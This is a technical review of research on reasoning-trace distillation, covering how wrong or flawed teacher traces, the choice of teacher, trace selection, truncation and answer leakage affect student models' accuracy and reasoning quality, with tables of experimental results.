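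To find out why mistakes in traces affect self-distillation so little, the researchers compared how different contexts would change the student's token probabilities. They scored the similarity of these changes, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. For image problems, two right traces scored 0.77, and a right and a wrong trace scored 0.72. A right solution to a different problem scored only 0.34. Replacing only the final answer of a right trace with a wrong one left the similarity at 0.98. A right and a wrong trace would therefore push the student in nearly the same direction on most of its own tokens, with the largest difference near the end.

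The answer took up 2.3% of the tokens in the student's attempts at image problems and 0.7% in its attempts at text problems. These low shares may make the method look more robust than it is, because 69% of the attempts hit a limit of 1,024 tokens before stating an answer. The wrong traces also came from problems that the teacher had solved at least once, so many of them were probably nearly correct.

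### How little of a wrong trace is wrong

In supervised fine-tuning too, a wrong answer makes up very little of what the student trains on. In an 8,000-token trace that ends in a three-token answer, the answer is 0.04% of the tokens. *Shape of Thought* measured an average loss of 0.58 per token at the start of training on wrong traces, so the whole trace would have a loss of about $8{,}000 \times 0.58 = 4{,}640$.

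The trace usually states the result before the final answer, so the student only has to predict that the result will be repeated. If the student gives each of the answer's three tokens a probability of 0.9, they add about 0.3 to the loss, or less than 0.01% of the total. Training on these tokens teaches the student to report the result it has reached, which is desirable even when the result is wrong.

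The mistake itself is more visible in the loss. If it enters at one token to which the student gave a probability of only 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, still only 0.1% of the total. The other 99.9% comes from tokens before and after the mistake, most of which may be sound. For example, after the restaurant trace has calculated a tip of 16 dollars from the entrees alone, the line 80 + 16 = 96 is correct arithmetic. Since the loss for each token depends on the text before it, training on this line teaches the student to add correctly.

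*Shape of Thought* reports a manual review of a small sample of traces. Six of ten traces with wrong answers by the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had only minor problems, while four of ten traces with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

In one of the flawed traces, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. Three choices include both mathematics courses and six include exactly one, for a total of nine. The trace also reaches nine, but by counting the first three choices three times and leaving out the other six. A filter that checks final answers against a reference would keep this trace and reject one with sound reasoning but a slip in the last addition. Sorting traces this way makes the reasoning in "right" and "wrong" training sets less different, which reduces the difference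 an experiment can find between models trained on them.

### Slips and errors that spread

A miscalculation usually makes only one step invalid. The numbers after it are wrong, but the operations can all be valid. A false formula makes every step that uses it invalid. If a 40-step solution gets one multiplication wrong at step 5, the student model still trains on 39 sound steps. If the solution adopts a false formula at step 5 and applies it ten more times, the student trains on eleven bad steps, and on repeated examples of the formula being used as if it were reliable.

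According to *Shape of Thought*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) found that language models tolerate large amounts of training data with isolated miscalculations but are very sensitive to even small amounts of data with logical errors that corrupt all later steps.

*Shape of Thought* also tests the second kind of error. The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to write completely flawed solutions, and it produced ones with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with correct traces in different proportions and trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on each mixture. The table shows the resulting accuracy on MATH-500.

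| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Right traces | 23% |
| Naturally occurring wrong traces | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed, 75% right | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |

The naturally occurring wrong traces were about as useful as a mixture in which a quarter of the traces were completely flawed. Training on completely flawed traces alone made the student worse than it was before training. Wording alone can't explain the difference between the two kinds of wrong trace, since the same model wrote both and the student predicted both about equally well at the start of training.

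Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct, with a slip in arithmetic or an index that starts at the wrong number. Their result therefore shows that small mistakes in otherwise competent solutions do little harm. It may not hold for traces from a teacher model that gets the basic concepts of the subject wrong.

### A manner of working

A student that can improve without right answers must be learning something else from the traces. Yu and colleagues suggest that it mainly learns how to work through a problem by breaking it into parts, writing out the steps and continuing through a long derivation. They support this with three further experiments.

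The first test used the same problems the students had been trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of them before training and 34.6% after training only on traces that ended in wrong answers. Training on right traces instead raised the figure to 36.4%. The students had evidently not memorised many answers, right or wrong.

They then varied the number of problems while keeping the teacher's total attempts at 64,000. The six versions ranged from 500 problems attempted 128 times each to 16,000 problems attempted four times each. This time they kept only correct traces. The students' average scores were almost the same in all versions, so a wide range of problems brought little benefit at this scale. This seems to conflict with Ahmad and colleagues' emphasis on variety, but that team was training on hard programming problems with up to 445,618 traces. A student may learn a general way of working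 from a few hundred problems and still need many more to learn the algorithms used in competitions.

In the last experiment, students trained only on problems they could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. There were 444 such problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base. The gains were close to those from 3,000 random problems, although the solutions contained few facts that were new to the students.

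*Stepwise-Querying* (2026) cites an earlier finding that shuffling or deleting the steps of a trace does more harm than a wrong answer. Its own students also did better when trained on unfiltered traces than on correct ones only. The s1K dataset, from *s1* (2025), has 1,000 examples selected from 59,000. According to the Hugging Face model card for *OpenThinker-32B*, s1.1-32B, a model the s1 project trained on 1,000 examples, scored 64.7% on AIME 2024, close to the 66.0% of the student trained on all of OpenThoughts-114k. But s1-32B, also trained on 1,000 examples, scored only 36.0%, so a small set isn't enough by itself.

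### What the students already knew

A student can learn a way of working from flawed solutions only if it already knows enough to apply it. Most students in these experiments did. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.1% of the test problems in a single attempt and 62.8% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on wrong traces raised these figures to 43.2% and 69.5%. The single-attempt score rose much more, so training mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Training on correct traces gave almost identical results, 42.8% and 69.6%.

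One exception is Countdown, where the students started from nothing without examples and wrong traces were only half as good as right ones. Another is image problems that only the teacher could solve, where wrong traces brought less than half the gain from right ones. Among the students Yu and colleagues trained, Llama lost the most from wrong traces under the standard loss. It was also the only one outside the Qwen family, whose models often start with strong mathematics skills. But Llama kept 95% of the gain under the other loss, so its starting skills may not explain the result.

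Some problems without reference answers have solutions that no one has been able to check. If a developer uses a strong teacher model to give a student model new knowledge, such as the properties of an unfamiliar compound, the student has little prior knowledge to counteract a false statement. Experiments on competition mathematics with Qwen students can't show how often the student would repeat such a statement.

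### Mistakes that repeat

The small share of the loss that a mistake takes up is also a poor guide when many traces contain the same one. Consider the point in a solution where the writer either includes the appetizer in the tip or leaves it out. Let $q$ be the share of training traces that leave it out, and $p$ the student's probability of doing so. The average loss at this point is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

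which is smallest when $p = q$. The thousands of other tokens in each trace don't appear in this formula. If 60% of the traces leave out the appetizer, a student that fits the data perfectly leaves it out 60% of the time. If it always writes its most probable continuation, it leaves it out every time.

Scattered mistakes have a much weaker effect. If ten different mistakes each occur in 4% of the traces and the other 60% are right, the right step remains by far the most probable. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues' students improved on problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. Each problem had up to 16 wrong traces, which can go wrong in different places, and at each place most of the other traces may be right.

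Keeping only the traces with the most common answer can remove every right trace for a problem. In the earlier example, one wrong answer was more likely (45%) than the right one (35%), so about a third of the traces have the right answer if the developer keeps them all. If the developer filters by vote and the wrong answer is the most common, every trace used to train the student on that problem has the same wrong answer. Filtering by a judge or by agreement between programs can have the same effect when the judge or the programs make the same mistake as the teacher. Across a whole dataset, such filters usually raise the share of right traces, but the wrong traces they keep are more alike than those they remove.

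None of the experiments above isolates the harm from a vote's mistakes. Yu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Ahmad and colleagues all trained on traces that didn't match a reference answer or failed a test, and these include isolated mistakes as well as errors shared across traces. To measure the harm from a vote's mistakes, a developer would have to take problems with known answers, run the vote without using those answers, and then train one student on the wrong traces that won and another on correct traces for the same problems.

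## How much do the choice of teacher and the form of its traces matter?

Two teachers that solve the same problems about equally well can write traces that differ greatly in how much they help a student. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers in the experiments that led to OpenThoughts3, keeping the rest of the pipeline constant. The table shows the student's scores after training on each teacher's solutions to mathematics problems. The average covers all eight tests.

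| Teacher | Average | Mathematics tests | Programming tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6 | 49.0 | 7.1 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger solver overall, leading QwQ-32B by 8 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, 9 on the programming test CodeElo and 23 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam problems. But the two are about equal in competition mathematics, where Moshkov and colleagues measured 79.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 78.1% for QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, and 53.0% and 55.9% on HMMT. The programming data is therefore a clearer example of a weaker solver teaching better. The student averaged 44.2% when trained on QwQ-32B's programming traces and 42.3% when trained on DeepSeek-R1's. QwQ-32B and the student both belong to the Qwen family, which may have helped the student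 learn from its traces.

### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested many more combinations. Eleven teacher models solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and five student models trained on each teacher's traces, for 55 pairings. The researchers repeated every pairing with three separate sets of traces. The table shows the students' average accuracy on four mathematics tests for eight of the teachers, ordered by the teachers' own scores.

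| Teacher | Own score | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 28.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
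| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 30.6 | 22.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 has about 170 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but the smaller model was clearly the better teacher for three of the five students and about as good for the other two. Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Magistral-Small solve about the same number of problems, yet Magistral-Small's students scored 8 to 15 points higher.

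The teachers' own scores predicted their students' scores poorly, with an average Spearman's rank correlation of 0.23. This measure is 1 if two rankings have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. The share of correct answers among the traces was also a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.33. A developer who picks a teacher by accuracy, or by how many of its traces pass a check, may therefore pick a bad one.

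The best teacher also depends on the student. For Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-R1 was within half a point of the best teacher, but for Qwen3-4B it was six points behind. A shared model family explains only part of this, because DeepSeek-R1 was about as good a teacher for Llama as any Qwen model.

### Informative alignment

Yang, Lai and colleagues argue that a trace should contain steps that the student probably wouldn't have written, but that are still among the options it considers plausible. They call this combination informative alignment, and measure it with two numbers for each token of the trace. The surprisal is $s_k = -\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the student gives to the token before training. The rank $r_k$ is the token's place when all possible next tokens are sorted by probability, so the student's favourite has rank 1. The measure for the whole trace is the rank-surprisal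 ratio:

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k, 100)}{\sum_k s_k}$$

A low ratio is better. The limit of 100 keeps a few very unlikely tokens from dominating the sum.

Suppose a student model would most likely calculate the 18-dollar tip on a restaurant bill separately, and a trace could contain any of three three-token pieces. The first calculates the tip separately. The second multiplies the bill by 1.2, which is the student's second most likely approach. The third switches to a notation the student rarely uses. The numbers are invented.

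| Piece | Probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.43 | 6.9 |
| Second choice | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 2.63 | 1.5 |
| Foreign | 0.9, 0.001, 0.8 | 1, 60, 1 | 62 | 7.24 | 8.6 |

The expected piece has a high ratio because there is little to learn from it, and the foreign piece has one because its middle token is far down the list. An average of the surprisals alone would rank the expected piece first.

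Across the 11 teachers, the ratio's correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86, and ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for individual students. Average surprisal alone had a correlation of 0.49. Estimating the ratio from 200 traces per teacher gave the same correlation as using 5,000. But the correlation varied with the limit for the ranks, falling to 0.70 with a limit of 50 and 0.82 with 500. The chosen limit of 100 did best, so 0.86 may be somewhat optimistic for new teachers and students. All the training traces were in mathematics.

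The researchers also used the ratio to choose traces. For each problem, they had 33 candidates, three from each teacher, and kept the one with the lowest ratio for the student being trained. Students trained on these traces scored 6 to 8 points higher than students trained on randomly chosen candidates. Four of the five students also did slightly better than when trained on traces from the best single teacher.

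The ratio can be calculated without an answer, which makes it convenient for problems that have no reference answer. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish a helpful surprise from a mistake. If the second-choice token in the example had left out the appetizer, the ratio would have been just as low. Developers worried about wrong traces still need a separate check.

### Corrections that the student can reproduce

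*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* applies a related idea to the student's own mistakes:

1. The student attempts each problem five times. Problems that it always solves drop out.
2. The method sorts the other problems by the student's errors. They are "stubborn" if at least 60% of the attempts are wrong and at least 80% of the wrong ones give the same answer. They are "inconsistent" if at least 60% are wrong but the wrong answers vary more, and "sporadic" if fewer than 60% are wrong.
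3. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads one wrong attempt and writes five corrections, with different instructions for each type of error. Where possible, a correction keeps the attempt up to the first mistake and continues correctly from there.
4. The method discards corrections that miss the reference answer and keeps the one that the student is most likely to reproduce.

The score in the last step covers only the first eight sentences after the mistake. If $x$ is the problem, $u$ the part of the attempt that the correction keeps, and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the tokens of those eight sentences, it is

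$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(c_i \mid x, u, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the student's probability. The argument for such a short window is that the student mainly needs help with getting away from its mistake. Once it has done that, the later steps are fairly predictable whichever correction it follows.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for students trained on the same problems, with one correct trace for each.

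| Trace for each problem | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solution, written without seeing the mistake | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Random correct correction | 76.6 | 79.0 |
| Correction with the highest score | 79.0 | 80.0 |

All the traces reached the right answer, so the difference between the last two rows (2.4 points for Llama and 1.0 for DeepSeek-Math) comes only from the form of the correction. Scoring the whole correction instead of eight sentences reduced Llama's result to 77.3%.

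Using one set of instructions for all three types of error reduced it much further, to 72.9%. That is also worse than training on solutions by a teacher that never saw the student's mistakes, so the instructions, which asked for minimal changes, may have been poor. The drop therefore doesn't prove that sorting the errors adds six points.

This score rewards high probability, which was a poor predictor of results in the comparison of 11 teachers. The two findings are compatible because every candidate here corrects a mistake the student made, so even the most probable one contains something new.

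The method uses reference answers both to find the mistakes and to filter the corrections. A vote among the student's attempts can't replace reference answers for stubborn problems, because by the definition above at least three of the five attempts share a wrong answer, and the vote always picks it. A developer without an answer key would have to trust the teacher's answers instead.

### Different answers to the same problem

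If a developer samples a teacher several times per question and keeps every answer, some questions will have contradictory solutions. Guha and colleagues tested one, four and 16 answers per question, with and without removing duplicate questions. They fixed the training set at 31,600 examples, so the sets with 16 answers per question covered only about 2,000 questions.

In science, with exact duplicates removed, the average score over eight tests was 35.0% with one answer per question, 35.8% with four and 36.2% with 16. The standard errors were 0.4 or 0.5 points, so the rise may be due to chance. In mathematics, four answers worked best and 16 came second. The developers chose 16 for the final dataset because it yields far more examples from the same questions.

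These experiments used unfiltered answers, so the repeated solutions must sometimes have disagreed. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, solves only about half of the HMMT problems in a single attempt. The disagreements evidently did no serious damage, but their effect can't be isolated because the number of questions varied at the same time.

Traces that reach different answers to the same problem should do little harm by contradicting each other, because each trace is a separate training example and the student never has to reconcile them. The wrong traces may do harm, but they would do at least as much if all the traces agreed on the wrong answer.

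### Several teachers in one training set

*Falcon-H1R* suggests that its mixture of teachers did worse than the best single teacher because the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted. The 55 pairings allow a rough test of this. Yang, Lai and colleagues also trained each student on a mixture, with one trace per problem chosen at random from those of the 11 teachers. If mixing does no harm in itself, each student's result should be close to the average of its 11 single-teacher results.

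| Student | Best single teacher | Average of 11 single teachers (calculated) | Random mixture | Mixture chosen by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.4 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.9 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 46.6 | 45.7 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.2 | 28.8 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 23.0 | 22.1 | 28.5 |

The random mixture scored 6 to 8 points below the best teacher but only 0.4 to 1.3 points below the teachers' average. So most of the loss came from including traces by teachers that suited the student badly, and conflicting styles can explain at most a small part of it. The last column also shows that traces chosen from many teachers can match those of the best teacher, although selecting by the ratio may have drawn most of them from a few similar teachers.

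Teachers can also disagree about the answer. Feng (2026), in *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit*, studied this with a student of only 64 million parameters. The student had to judge claims and answer questions about restaurants from customer reviews, or say that the evidence was insufficient. Three small teachers each responded to 4,330 examples. A filter trained on 353 human-labeled examples estimated whether each response had reached the right decision.

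Accuracy on 267 test examples was 38% after training on one teacher's responses, 47% with all three teachers' and 66% with all three teachers' filtered responses. These figures overstate the filter's benefit, because "insufficient evidence" was the right response to 156 of the examples, and a student that always gave it would score 58%. Filtering made the student more cautious. A variant that also gave more weight to the responses the filter rated most reliable reached 63%, but never correctly identified a false claim. Adding teachers did not reduce accuracy in this experiment, but the student, the teachers and the task are too unusual to draw many conclusions from about reasoning traces in mathematics.

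### The same method for similar problems

A single teacher can also solve similar problems in different ways. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*. One problem asks how far a driver gets in 4 hours after covering 60 miles in 1.5 hours, and the other asks how many widgets a factory makes in 8 hours if it makes 150 in 5. Without guidance, the teacher finds the speed and multiplies in the first case, but sets up a proportion in the second. Both methods are correct, but the researchers suspected that a small student learns more easily if the teacher always uses the same method for similar problems.

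D-RPC builds a collection of short plans, such as "compute the unit rate, then multiply by the count". The teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, first solves 5% of the training problems, and D-RPC groups the resulting plans by purpose. For every training problem, it then looks up the most similar plans, and the teacher follows or adapts one of them.

This beat ordinary step-by-step solutions by an average of 3.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B across five tests. But D-RPC changes the prompt and the trace format as well as the plans, so the researchers also trained students on traces in the new format with random plans or no plans. The table shows the results for AQUA and for MATH, a set of competition problems. The second column gives the number of distinct plans in the MATH traces.

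| Traces | Plans | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen | AQUA, Llama | AQUA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step solutions | – | 41.6 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| New format, no suggested plan | 5,210 | 48.9 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 72.2 |
| New format, random plans | 2,541 | 48.9 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 73.9 |
| New format, matching plans (D-RPC) | 868 | 48.8 | 59.7 | 67.5 | 74.8 |
| D-RPC without wrong answers | 700 | 48.8 | 60.4 | 65.8 | 74.3 |

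The matching plans made the traces far more uniform but did not improve results on MATH, where the whole gain came from the new prompt and format. One likely reason is that the ordinary prompt limited the teacher to six sentences, while the new one asked for detailed calculations in every step. On AQUA, scores were 1.0 and 2.5 points higher with matching plans than without them, but that test has only 254 questions.

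The paper also proves a bound on the student's expected loss that depends on the number of plans, $K$. One term contains $\log K$ and shrinks as the collection gets smaller. Another grows when more problems lack a suitable plan, so a medium-sized collection should work best. On GSM8K, accuracy was highest with 75 plans, at 84.3%, against 82.9% to 83.3% for smaller and larger collections, but repeated runs varied by almost as much as this difference.

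In the study in the last row of the table, GPT-5.1's final answers were wrong for 1.6% of the training problems in a science set, 5.0% in GSM8K, 11.7% in AQUA, 19.3% in a set of commonsense questions and 25.2% in MATH. Some of the MATH errors may be formatting errors, since the prompt required a number and some of the answers are expressions. Removing all traces with wrong answers changed the students' scores by −1.8 to +0.7 points. At these error rates, the amount of detail in the traces mattered much more than filtering them.

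### Summaries and languages

A single training example can also contradict itself, because reasoning models usually write a long trace and then a short summary for the user. If the trace reaches 108 dollars but the summary gives 96, the student learns to give answers that don't match its reasoning.

Moshkov and colleagues prevented this when they replaced the summaries in OpenMathReasoning. DeepSeek-R1's summaries sometimes gave only the final answer, and the team needed fuller ones to train a model that compares solutions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote four new summaries for each trace. The team dropped any whose answer differed from the trace's and kept the longest of the rest. If none remained, they discarded the example, which removed at most 5% of the examples. This check doesn't show that the answer is right or that the summary describes the steps accurately.

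The team didn't train a student on the mismatched summaries, so their effect is unmeasured. But a student tends to repeat a mistake about as often as it appears in the data, so if 2% of the summaries contradict their traces, the student may contradict itself in about 2% of its answers. If the trace was right, such a contradiction always spoils the answer the user sees, while a mistake early in a trace doesn't always do so. Dropping the mismatches has little downside and seems worthwhile even without an experiment.

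In a small experiment, Guha and colleagues removed non-English answers from their mathematics data. The student then averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.6% for a student trained on a random selection of the same size, a difference within the margin of error. The experiment measured accuracy on tests, and a developer may still want to remove such traces so that users can read what the student writes.

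### Cut-off and overlong traces

Developers normally discard traces that hit the length limit, which Moshkov and colleagues set at 16,384 tokens. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training students on incomplete reasoning. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and kept only the beginning, only the end, or both without the middle. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500.

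| Student and data | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 1,000 traces | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 1,000 traces | 63.9 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100,000 traces | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 100,000 traces | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

Removing the end of a trace lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's score by about 3 to 4 points but did little or no harm to the other two students. Removing the beginning, where the trace sets up the problem, was worse for every student. Removing the middle did no harm, although it leaves a gap that the following steps don't explain.

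Hwang and colleagues attribute this to repeated checks and abandoned attempts in the middle of long traces. They also removed parts of traces and had a model write the answer from what was left. The answers changed least when the missing part came from the middle.

The claim that shortened traces are *better* has weaker support. They raised the largest student's average by 1.7 points, almost entirely because of AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Its score there rose from 64.4% to 68.9%, or from 58 to 62 successes in 90 attempts. The gains for the other students were also below two points, but all four were positive.

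How traces are shortened matters more than how short they are. For the largest student, keeping randomly chosen steps lowered the average from 73.5% to 70.9%, while having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 compress the traces lowered it to 60.1%. The compression was meant to preserve the essential reasoning, but Hwang and colleagues suspect that it disrupted the reasoning's structure and typical wording. Choosing short traces instead of shortening long ones had no clear effect. When Guha and colleagues selected the shortest answers to mathematics questions, the student averaged 41.1%, again within the margin of error of a random selection.

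## What else does the student learn from the traces?

Wrong traces often do little harm to a student's test scores, which count right answers. But the student also learns to write explanations, and these can get worse while its answers improve. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this in medicine in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*.

In one study, the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two traces for each of 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. The student, Qwen3-8B, was trained on these traces. On 1,273 test questions, its single-attempt accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, and the accuracy of a vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. But the share of its reasoning steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The share in the teacher's traces was 17.3%,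 so the student did not simply copy the teacher's errors.

### Judging one step at a time

The audit took one trace per question from each model and split it at numbered steps or, if there were none, at paragraphs. Kimi-K2.6 then judged the steps one at a time, seeing only the question, the correct option and the step itself, so a convincing overall argument couldn't affect its labels. It was told to ignore tone and confidence and to label each step correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rate is the share of wrong steps among those labeled correct or wrong.

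On one question, both the original and the trained Qwen3-8B chose the right option. But when ruling out another option, the trained model mistook an impaired ability to dilute urine for an impaired ability to concentrate it. The original model's step about that option was correct.

A step counts as wrong if any claim in it is false, so an error rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the claims are false. The rate rose because the number of wrong steps per question increased from about 2.4 to 3.2, while the number of correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2. The drop in correct steps contributed more. The gap was about as large between steps of similar length, which suggests that the trained model isn't just packing more claims into each step. It was still 13 to 15 percentage points when Jiang and colleagues cut all traces into sentence groups or blocks of equal length.

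Since judges make mistakes, two clinical experts independently labelled 450 of the steps, 150 from each model. They didn't know which model had produced a step or what the judge had decided. The table shows the percentage of wrong steps, with the experts' figures weighted to represent all eligible steps.

| Who judged | Student before training | Student after training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
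| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| First expert | 22.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| Second expert | 23.7 | 36.6 | 8.3 |

The experts gave the same label to 81.6% of the steps. Both found fewer errors than the judge and a smaller increase, of about 13 points, but they ranked the three models in the same order as the judge. Most of the errors were serious. The first expert marked 53 of the trained student's steps wrong, and 48 of these were medically false or clinically critical.

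A filter on the final answer would not remove these steps. On the 784 questions where both versions of the student chose the right option, the judge's error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. This matters if a developer shows the traces to users or uses them to train another model.

### Why the answers improved anyway

The vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. On 123 of the 159, the right option had already come second in the original model's vote. Training mostly helped the student choose an answer it already produced some of the time, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments with mathematics.

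A small shift in probability can change which of four options the student picks, but a sound explanation needs many separate facts, and checking the final answer tests few of them. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest that the student learned the form of an expert's explanation without the knowledge to fill it in correctly. The trained student used cautious words like "may" and "likely" about as often as before, so its wording gives readers little warning of errors.

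They repeated the audit with other students and subject areas to see where the effect stops. The first five rows of the table come from 500 MedQA questions per model. The last two rows come from separate students trained on traces for GSM8K's word problems and for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Student and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong steps before | Wrong steps after |
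|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 71.6 | 74.4 | 29.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 | 80.8 | 31.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 | 84.2 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 | 73.6 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 | 67.6 | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.6 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6 | 94.6 | 9.2 | 8.6 |

Mistral-7B started with so little medical knowledge that training improved both its answers and its steps, though the judge was uncertain about 15% of its steps after training. The error rate hardly changed on the science questions, which need only short explanations closely tied to the answer. It may have risen on GSM8K simply because 8.8% of the teacher's steps were wrong, compared with 6.7% of the student's before training.

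The share of wrong steps rose less in larger Qwen students than in the 8-billion-parameter one. It also rose less with a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, reaching 41.1% after training, but that teacher raised the voted accuracy by only 4.1 points instead of 9.4. Jiang and colleagues trained each student once, so the differences between students are less certain than the overall pattern.

Training only on valid traces would not fully prevent a model from giving right answers with invalid traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tests this with models the size of GPT-2 and artificial word problems whose traces a program can check. After training on valid traces only, 31.6% of the right answers to the hardest problems still came with an invalid trace. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on traces swapped between unrelated problems. It still correctly answered 82% of problems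 like those in its training set, but none of its traces were valid. Its answers evidently did not depend on the written trace being valid, although the model may have done useful computation internally.

### Traces written with the answer shown

Part of the medical effect came from the 870 traces, 4.3% of the 20,356, that the teacher wrote after being shown the right option. Jiang and colleagues first had the teacher answer each question without help, and kept the traces that reached the right option. If it was wrong five times in a row, they showed it the right option and asked it to reason towards that.

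They then trained a second student without these traces, which made up 4.3% of the data, and compared the two on 500 questions. The average increase in wrong steps per question was 16.0 points for the first student and 11.8 for the second, so the traces accounted for about a quarter of the increase. The true share could be anywhere from an eighth to two fifths. The removed traces also belonged to the questions that were hardest for the teacher, so difficulty may have contributed. The weaker teacher saw the answer for 11.0% of its traces, yet its student's error rate rose less.

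An answer shown to the teacher can also leak into the student's writing more literally. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on traces for 18,388 patient cases. The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family, saw the correct diagnosis for every case and was instructed not to use it explicitly until the end.

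One case described an 18-year-old with mild weakness of the face and palate and a slightly raised muscle enzyme. The teacher described these as classic signs of nemaline myopathy, a muscle disease, and then wrote, "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy". "Ground truth" means the known correct answer, which was in the teacher's prompt but is never in the student's. Supervised fine-tuning still trains the student to write the teacher's sentence.

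The student cited a diagnosis as known in 678 of 2,000 test cases (33.9%). That diagnosis was wrong in 604 of those cases (89.1%), and the student repeated it as its final answer in 74.5% of the 604. These roughly 450 cases make up more than a fifth of the test.

Singh and colleagues then deleted all such phrases from the training traces with a simple text-matching program and trained a second student. The second student cited a supposedly known diagnosis in only 3 of the 2,000 cases. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with cases grouped by what the first student wrote.

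| What the first student wrote | Cases | First student | Student with filtered traces | Teacher, diagnosis hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supposed known diagnosis | 1,322 | 20.5 | 21.9 | 17.9 |
| A correct one | 74 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 29.7 |
| A wrong one | 604 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| All cases | 2,000 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 15.5 |

Citing a wrong diagnosis probably lowers the student's accuracy by about 8 points. Accuracy was 2.7% in the 604 cases where the student did this and 20.5% otherwise, but part of that gap exists because the 604 cases were harder. The filtered student and the teacher scored only about 10% on them.

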